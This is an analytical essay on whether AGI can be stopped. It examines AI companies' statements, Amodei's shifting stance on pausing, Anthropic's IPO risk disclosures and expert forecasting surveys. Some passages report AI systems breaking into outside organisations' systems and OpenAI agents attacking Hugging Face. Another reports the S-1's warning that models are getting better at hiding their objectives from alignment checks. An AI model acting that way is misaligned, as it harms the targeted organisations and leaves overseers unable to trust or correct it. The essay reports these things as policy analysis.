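Developers' behaviour supports this objection. They began with chatbots that answered questions and now sell agents that operate computers and write software, and customers freely prefer the agents.

But whether firms choose agents over tools also depends on who pays for the damage agents do. Suppose an agent saves a firm $100 per job compared with a tool, but causes $200,000 of damage in one job out of a thousand. The expected damage is $200 per job, twice the saving. The firm will choose the agent if other people bear that cost, and the tool if the law makes the firm pay. Such damage has already occurred. According to KTVU, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outside organisations' systems in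 2026, in several cases during tests of their hacking ability.

Liability alone would not be enough. Agents will probably become more reliable, and a firm can't compensate anyone for a disaster that destroys it too. An army might also accept risks that a business wouldn't. Aguirre's plan would then need the same kind of international enforcement as a ban on AGI. Still, laws partly determine whether tools or agents are more profitable, so the choice between them is less one-sided than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

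### Who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues that companies should not set the pace of AI. Events in 2026 give his objection some support. Anthropic chose the length of its delay and will decide when its safety work is good enough to end it. OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume training. Both companies had a financial interest in these decisions, and the people a mistake would affect had no vote in them.

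The companies largely agree with him in principle. Amodei says voluntary action isn't enough and safety rules must become mandatory for every frontier developer. He had already argued in June that the government should test models and be able to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Altman wrote that it would soon be up to society to decide how far to let AI surpass human intelligence, in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

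Some critics think such laws would serve the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that large developers can afford the lawyers and would use the rules to keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI but none on controlling the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports.

The worry about officials is reasonable, and Amodei needs a better answer to it. The suspicion about his motives is less convincing, because he opposes protections that a company would ask for if it wanted the law to shelter it. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued.

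But the companies still strongly influence what the public gets to decide. Anthropic suggested the length of the wait and OpenAI suggested the yardstick. Amodei also treats whether to build AGI as a closed question, because he considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and governments could try to remove it by negotiating. If he wouldn't, he is judging whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, and voters are just as entitled to judge that.

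OpenAI leaves a little more room to choose not to build superintelligence. It says it would give up on the technology altogether rather than let humanity lose control of the future by building it, and it wants every frontier developer to promise the same. Without a law, though, OpenAI would itself judge whether that control was at risk.

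## What AI companies say about AGI's arrival

AI companies make five kinds of statement about AGI, and each calls for a different test:

- A forecast is a prediction that AGI will arrive, usually by some date. People can check it once the date has passed.
- An aim is a statement of what a company intends to build. It is good evidence of the company's plans but not of whether they will work.
- A claim of necessity is a claim that nobody can stop AGI. To test it, one has to ask what would happen if governments tried.
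- A warning is a statement that AGI could do great harm.
- A legal disclosure is something a company tells investors because the law requires it. Investors can sue if it misleads them.

One sentence often serves two of these purposes. In "The Intelligence Age", a September 2024 essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and that it might take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there". This is a forecast, but also an aim, because Altman runs one of the companies trying to build superintelligence.

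### OpenAI

In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

In his email to Musk, Altman used the claim that AI was unstoppable to justify creating a rival to Google, but he gave no argument for the claim. He probably believed it, since he wasn't writing for the public, though he did want Musk's support.

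In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise is a sensible aim if the worry is a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, less hostility between teams makes disaster less likely, and a team that joins its rival is no longer hostile to it. But keeping the promise would not prevent AGI, since the other project would continue with OpenAI's help. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI to qualify. It has never announced that one does, although several rivals now describe themselves as close to AGI.

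In 2019, Altman told the New York Times that technology happens because it is possible, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Taken literally, the remark is false, because people can do many things that nobody has done. It also leaves out that the bomb was built because a government at war paid for it.

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in "Governance of superintelligence" that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and it is part of the path technology is already on. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail, so "we have to get it right".

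This is more careful than the 2019 remark. The three call prevention difficult rather than impossible, and they name a policy that might work, so their claim is that the drawbacks of prevention would be too great. Whether they would be is partly a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. The drawbacks may also be smaller than the three suggest, at least at first. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would start with chip factories and large data centres, although it would become more intrusive as training got cheaper.

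The same post proposes an international agency that could inspect advanced AI projects, and raises the possibility of an agreement to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. So in 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought that governments might control the pace of AI, even though they doubted that anyone could stop it.

Their later statements are mostly forecasts and aims. Altman's forecast of "a few thousand days" in "The Intelligence Age" covers March 2030 to June 2038, if the phrase means between 2,000 and 5,000 days. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) he sounded surer, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He wrote that systems that could work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He also described OpenAI as a superintelligence research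 company before anything else.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and Altman said OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet it. An automated AI researcher is also not the same as AGI, since it would do one kind of job, but it could bring AGI closer through recursive self-improvement.

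In November 2026, OpenAI promised to give up on superintelligence if necessary. That doesn't fit well with its leaders' position in 2023 that nobody could realistically stop superintelligence, because if they were right, OpenAI would achieve little by giving up. The promise makes more sense if other developers join it, as OpenAI wants. The company has therefore moved some way from saying that superintelligence can't be stopped towards saying that developers should be ready to stop.

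### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, Microsoft could have lost a great deal of money if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later, but its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

The charter's definition of AGI is hard to apply in a contract because people can disagree about what counts as "most economically valuable work." In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test measures profit rather than ability, so it could include a popular product far below human ability and exclude a brilliant system that lost money.

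OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, and gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed that condition as well. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technology's progress. Microsoft still has its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. So when a reporter asked that September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, answering yes would not have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

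### Anthropic before Amodei's essays

In "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023), Anthropic said that AI might have effects as large as those of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade. It didn't know how hard it would be to make such systems safe, so it described what it would do if the problem proved easy, intermediate or hopeless. If it proved hopeless, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If it was nearly hopeless, people might halt AI progress while safety research continued. Both plans assume that people could stop AI development if they had a good enough reason.

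In Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, the company explains why it builds AI. It admits that its position is peculiar, since it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history yet develops it. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

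Anthropic's reasoning in that sentence depends on the "if". Anthropic doesn't claim there that AI is coming regardless, and if it isn't, the sentence gives no reason to build it. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic thereby admits that other courses are possible, though it doesn't claim that it could change the present one alone.

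### What Amodei changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei no longer treats the arrival of "powerful AI" as conditional. He describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". His definition of powerful AI is more demanding than most people's definition of AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work by itself for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

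He writes that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be much further off. He thinks there is a decent chance of the early date and a very strong chance that it will arrive within the next few years. He also writes that if the past decade's steady improvement continues, which he says is not certain, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

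He is much surer that people can't stop it, and calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues in steps:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is very simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
2. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian states would keep going.
3. Nobody could persuade those states to stop, because AI is so valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

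The conclusion depends on the third step, because an agreement covering everyone would deal with the other two. Amodei is right that no such agreement exists, but two months earlier Scher and colleagues had published a detailed scheme for enforcing one, and he does not object to such schemes in his conclusion. He also suggests that AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire. That claim is about what will happen some day, and is very little evidence of whether a treaty could prevent AGI in the 2030s.

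Even in January, Amodei allowed for what he called a slight moderation. He said democracies could put authoritarian states a few years behind by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He also saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but said that justifying it would take better evidence of danger.

Anthropic went a little further in June, when its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company. The recommendation implies that slowing or pausing is possible, though it doesn't call for either.

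In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, behaving, in his words, like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

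In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

| | January | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Untenable | Not part of the plan | Infeasible and undesirable |
| Slowing | Substantial slowing untenable, slight moderation possible | Necessary | Necessary, with legal limits on speed |
| Authoritarian states | Nobody could persuade them to stop | Try to coordinate with them, as far as possible | Coordinate with China and keep export controls |

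The main change is that Amodei no longer rules out a substantial slowdown. In January he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away. If so, the extra year or two he hoped for in September would roughly double the wait, which most people would call substantial. He also became willing to slow down before anyone else had agreed to follow, though so far only with delays of weeks.

Amodei still wants democracies to build powerful AI first, still relies on chip controls to protect their lead, and still thinks developers can make AI safe. The January essay already included the idea of using part of the lead for caution, so he could fairly say that he wants to apply the same method more.

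Both of his reasons for changing his mind, the speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, are about danger. They are good reasons to try harder, but neither makes an agreement with China easier to enforce, so they don't rebut his January argument that slowing down was impractical. Still, his willingness to try now suggests that "fundamentally untenable" was too strong.

The word "undesirable" partly answers Mowshowitz's question whether Amodei would support a pause that everyone joined. If China verifiably stopped, Amodei would have less reason to fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, but he would still expect great benefits from AI and think that people can build it safely. So his case against stopping doesn't depend entirely on AI being inevitable.

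He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". "Core Views" has a similar plan for the hopeless case, but under that plan Anthropic would also have tried to get everyone else to stop. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him. The company dropped its formal pledge to pause in February, so outsiders have little to hold it to.

### The other companies

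Leaders of other companies range from near certainty about AGI to a refusal to use the term.

| Company | What its leader said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, 2025: AGI is about five to ten years away | Forecast |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025: "Developing superintelligence is now in sight" | Forecast and aim |
| xAI | Elon Musk, June 2025: it is happening whether or not he takes part, and he would rather take part than watch | Claim of necessity, used to justify an aim |
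| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, September 2025: AGI is now a certainty, and only a step towards superintelligence | Forecast without a date, and aim |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, July 2024: AGI may take two, five or ten years but will come within our lifetimes | Forecast |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, April 2024: talk of AGI is about "creating God", and he is an atheist | Denial that AGI is a sensible goal |

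Hassabis expects AGI soon but doesn't treat it as unstoppable. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He expects AGI because he expects the work to continue, but he can imagine circumstances in which it wouldn't.

Zuckerberg also leaves open what form superintelligence will take, though he treats its arrival as close to settled. In "Personal Superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether it empowers individuals or replaces much of society's work. The form he prefers is also the product that Meta hopes to sell.

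Musk's remark is a clear example of someone joining a project because he thinks he can't prevent it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and that July he announced xAI. He later said he had put off working on AI for years because of its dangers. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, he said he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

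Wu claimed certainty as strongly as any American executive has. His claim is evidence against the idea that belief in AGI is peculiar to San Francisco, though he was also announcing a large investment, which gave him strong reason to sound sure. Liang gave a wide range of dates for AGI and said that people within DeepSeek disagreed about how to reach it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is sceptical about AGI as a milestone. He said in February 2025 that companies claiming to have reached it are engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that a better test would be whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, denies that current methods will soon produce AGI, because he thinks language models, which learn mainly from text, will never reach human-level intelligence however large they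 get. Despite his doubts about timing, he has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Being wrong in a public essay has few consequences for its author, but a misleading prospectus can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October, between Amodei's two essays on pacing.

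The cover of the document states Anthropic's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the document, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But Anthropic also warns investors that it can't assure them it will achieve that purpose, a disclaimer that is standard for business plans but not for plans that concern all of humanity.

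Anthropic also tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warning in the prospectus may express a sincere fear, but it also helps protect the company legally if something goes wrong, because investors will have been told of the risk.

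For that reason, the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The length of Anthropic's risk section also proves little about the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose computers are not thought to threaten human survival, has 50,400.

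The prospectus is better evidence about how Anthropic works and makes money, because the company knows about those things. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A badly behaved model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company also warns that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". These admissions support Amodei's case for slowing down better than a general warning about extinction does.

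Other parts of the filing show why slowing down would be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Since late 2025, the company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. It must pay most of that even if it has no new model to sell. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

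None of this contradicts Amodei's essays, which also complain about commercial pressure. But the essays mainly explain why Anthropic wants to slow down, while the prospectus mainly describes what it would lose by doing so. They also differ in emphasis on regulation. Amodei asks for laws that would let the authorities block dangerous models, while the company lists "sweeping regulatory responses" among the things that could harm its business. These positions are compatible, since a law that is good for the public may still be bad for shareholders.

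The two are harder to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the filing's account of how much research the models already do. If he is right, investors are funding work that Anthropic's chief executive isn't sure any company should do.

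*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June, three days before its institute recommended preserving the option to pause. Anthropic assumes in the prospectus that development will continue, while the institute considers stopping it. The commentary warns against reading this as hypocrisy, and it need not be, because a company can plan to compete while asking for a rule that would also bind its competitors. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators but otherwise wants pacing to apply to the whole industry.

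The filing also shows who would decide whether to stop. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of its directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to stop, or to continue if its founders wanted to stop. The "we" in Amodei's "we would stop" is a very small group of people who probably have most of their wealth in the company.

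## How much the companies' forecasts prove

The leaders of frontier developers know things about AI that outsiders don't, so their forecasts deserve some weight. But they also gain a great deal if other people believe AGI is close, which is a reason to treat those forecasts with caution.

AI companies see their own models months before anyone else and can measure how much each increase in compute improves them. For example, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Outsiders couldn't check those results. Such inside knowledge gives a company a big advantage in predicting next year's abilities, but a much smaller one in predicting whether AGI will exist in 2035.

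An AI company has several reasons to say that AGI is coming soon. Investors will pay more for a share of a firm that might automate most work, and researchers want to join it. Politicians who think AGI is close may pass laws that favor the company so that their country gets there first. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI keep attracting money for longer than ordinary hype does because they concern a future too distant and vague for anyone to check. This is a fair criticism of promises that AGI will arrive some day, but forecasts that give a date can be proved wrong.

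### A worked example

Suppose you think there is a 25% chance of AGI within five years, and then a company announces that AGI is coming soon. If AGI really is that close, the company would say so with probability 0.95. If it isn't, the company would still say so with probability 0.80, because it wants investment or is sincerely mistaken. These numbers are illustrative. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

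P(AGI | "soon") = (0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.80) ≈ 0.28

The announcement raises the chance from 25% to about 28%. It is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it anyway.

If five companies made the same forecast independently, the chance would rise to 44%. But their leaders read the same papers, hire each other's staff and seek money from the same investors, so the fifth forecast adds very little evidence to the first.

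You would learn much more from a company that declined to say "soon". On the same assumptions, its silence would lower the chance to about 8%. Satya Nadella's scepticism about AGI is weaker evidence than it might seem, even though Microsoft sells AI. When he dismissed other companies' claims in February 2025, Microsoft still stood to lose a lot if OpenAI declared AGI, so his doubts also suited his company.

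### What a costly act adds

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act that involves sacrifice can be more convincing than a statement. A degree can show an employer that someone is capable if less capable people would find it too hard to get. Similarly, a sacrifice can show that a company's leaders believe what they say if leaders who didn't believe it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice.

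To see how much this proves, suppose leaders believe AGI is within five years in 80% of the cases where it is, and in 50% of the cases where it isn't. Suppose also that believers have a 40% chance of making a certain sacrifice, and other leaders a 5% chance. These numbers are illustrative too.

| What you learn | Chance that the leaders believe it | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
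| Nothing | 58% | 25% |
| They made the sacrifice | 92% | 33% |
| They certainly believe it | 100% | 35% |

The sacrifice almost proves that the leaders believe their forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. Even if we were certain the leaders were sincere, the chance of AGI would rise only to 35%, because sincere people are often wrong.

Real sacrifices are also hard to interpret as evidence about AGI. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count capital investment as useful evidence because investors with money at stake have made an informed bet. But an order for chips can pay off even if customers only want better coding assistants, so it is better evidence that the buyer expects demand than that AGI is coming. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that its leaders worry about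 their next model, but a model can be dangerous without being AGI.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His resignation is good evidence of his own belief. His claim about his colleagues is hearsay, but Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

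### Whether the belief follows the interest

Critics suspect that company leaders believe in AGI, or say they do, because it benefits them. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) discusses this charge as it applies to the leaders' warnings, and concludes that the leaders may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may still kill everyone. A forecast of AGI can likewise be both self-serving and correct.

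Some founders also held the belief before they had a company to promote. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in a 2009 blog post that for ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He had little to gain from saying so when most researchers thought the subject slightly disreputable. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is a weaker example, because Altman was already seeking support for a new AI project.

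This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it doesn't make the founders a reliable sample of informed opinion. Suppose a thousand researchers sincerely expect AGI at dates ranging from 2030 to 2100, and those who expect it earliest start AGI companies. The leaders of those companies would all sincerely say that AGI is coming soon, whether or not it was.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers were. Selection of this kind may explain the difference, because the developers' staff may have joined expecting explosive growth. They may also know more or have more to gain, and interviews can't separate these explanations.

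Having a stake in an outcome may also affect how people judge it more than whether they expect it. In 2023, two years before he co-founded Mechanize, Matthew Barnett described a likely future in which AI did nearly all work and people eventually lost power to it. He called this very bad. His forecast has hardly changed, but he now wants to speed up full automation and says a peaceful handover to AI would be good. Barnett says he chose his words poorly in 2023 and that his views have changed less than these statements suggest.

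### Forecasts that have come due

A better test of the leaders is whether their earlier forecasts came true. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no set of AGI forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate against. The forecasts below are well-known examples, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | 2025 | Missed on demanding definitions, but close for a forecast made so early |
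| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, March 2021 | Programs that can think "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Right, if one ignores the word "think" |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem like "a generally well educated human" | August 2026 | Largely right |
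| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly right, mainly in software |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of the code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
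| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights will probably arrive | End of 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |

The companies' leaders did best when they predicted a particular ability. They did worse on AI that surpasses people in general, and on how quickly businesses would change. A forecast of AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, is much more like the ones they got wrong.

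They have also been too cautious at times. In the same 2021 essay, Altman expected AI to make new scientific discoveries only in the decades after 2031. But the Los Angeles Times reports that AI systems have already answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades and helped design new viruses.

Loose wording makes some forecasts hard to score. When Amodei made his prediction about code in March 2025, he didn't say whose code he meant. That October he said it had come true within Anthropic and some companies it works with, which outsiders couldn't easily check. In 2024 he had written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which no outcome could prove wrong. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in March 2025, which will be settled within months. It told the American government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

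### What outsiders expect

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people. The first three rows below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from a survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

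| When researchers answered | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected date for every task moved 19 years closer in eight years. A job is a bundle of tasks, so the two columns should be close together, but in the latest survey they are 56 years apart. The answers also depend on the form of the question. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. If wording alone can double the predicted wait, the exact dates don't mean much.

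The trend is also less steady than it looks. When Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' respondents now give about the same dates, though the two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions.

Only 10% of those invited replied to the latest survey, and AI Impacts thinks it probably under-represents staff at frontier developers. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

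A more recent panel is more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year for agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

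The institute's strict definition of AGI partly explains the late dates. To qualify, a system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel might also take years to agree that such a system exists.

A poll that used a looser definition of AGI got very different results. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The poll is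 too small to support many further conclusions.

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that present methods are enough to reach AGI. LeCun now runs a company built on a different approach, so he too gains if people believe him. After Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't arrive by then, and Musk didn't take the bet. One of the tests Marcus proposed for the bet was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, a physical skill that most definitions of AGI leave out.

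Sceptics have made mistakes too. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later language models easily gave the right answer when asked what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that a right answer doesn't prove understanding, but his prediction would have misled anyone who relied on it.

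Professional forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. METR published a score of just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

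This record is a good reason not to dismiss the companies' forecasts just because outsiders disagree with them. But outsiders don't always guess too late. Researchers later moved their predicted dates further into the future for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016.

### What happens if people stop building

Most of these forecasts assume that people go on trying to build AGI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate when machines could do every task, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A treaty that halted frontier research would arguably be such a disruption, so respondents would have had to leave it out of their estimates. For narrower tasks, such as writing a hit song, Grace and colleagues asked when a well-funded laboratory could build the system within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to "ignore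 the question of whether they would choose to".

That assumption is sensible when asking about technology, but it sets aside the question that people who argue about inevitability need to answer. The survey did not make this assumption in its question about every job, and Grace and colleagues mention this as one difference that might help explain the later dates.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which measures AI's success at ordinary work tasks, projects that if progress continues at its recent pace, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. When Legg repeated his forecast in 2011, he assumed that nothing crazy would happen, such as a nuclear war. The forecast in Amodei's January essay likewise depended on continued steady improvement.

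The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume something different, that AGI arrives at all. Its panel could consider bans, and some of the 20% chance of no recognised AGI before 2100 may come from people who expect a ban. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* makes a similar point about forecasts of disaster. Some optimists may be optimistic because they expect governments to intervene, so it would be odd to cite their optimism as a reason for governments not to intervene.

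Two forecasters can therefore give the same overall probability but disagree about whether AGI is a matter of choice. Suppose both give a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. The first thinks the chance is 50% whether or not governments restrict development. The second thinks it is 60% if development continues and zero if governments stop it, with a five in six chance that it continues. Only the second thinks policy affects the outcome, but a survey would record the same answer from both.

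Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. (Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report, with human researchers directing and checking it, so even this advice isn't wholly independent of the companies.) Forecasters can answer conditional questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance, which apparently rose to 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Researchers could ask the same people how an enforced limit on training would change their estimate.

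Suppose a company is right that continued effort would produce AGI in 2028. We still wouldn't know what would happen if governments closed the largest data centres in 2027, but the decision whether to continue would matter more. Stopping work next year would change little if AGI were decades away under any policy, but if continued work will produce it in two years, the people who decide whether that work continues have a great deal of control over whether AGI exists in 2028.

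## How belief in AGI's arrival helps bring it about

Companies keep working on AGI partly because they and their investors expect the work to succeed, so a forecast that AGI will arrive can help bring it about.

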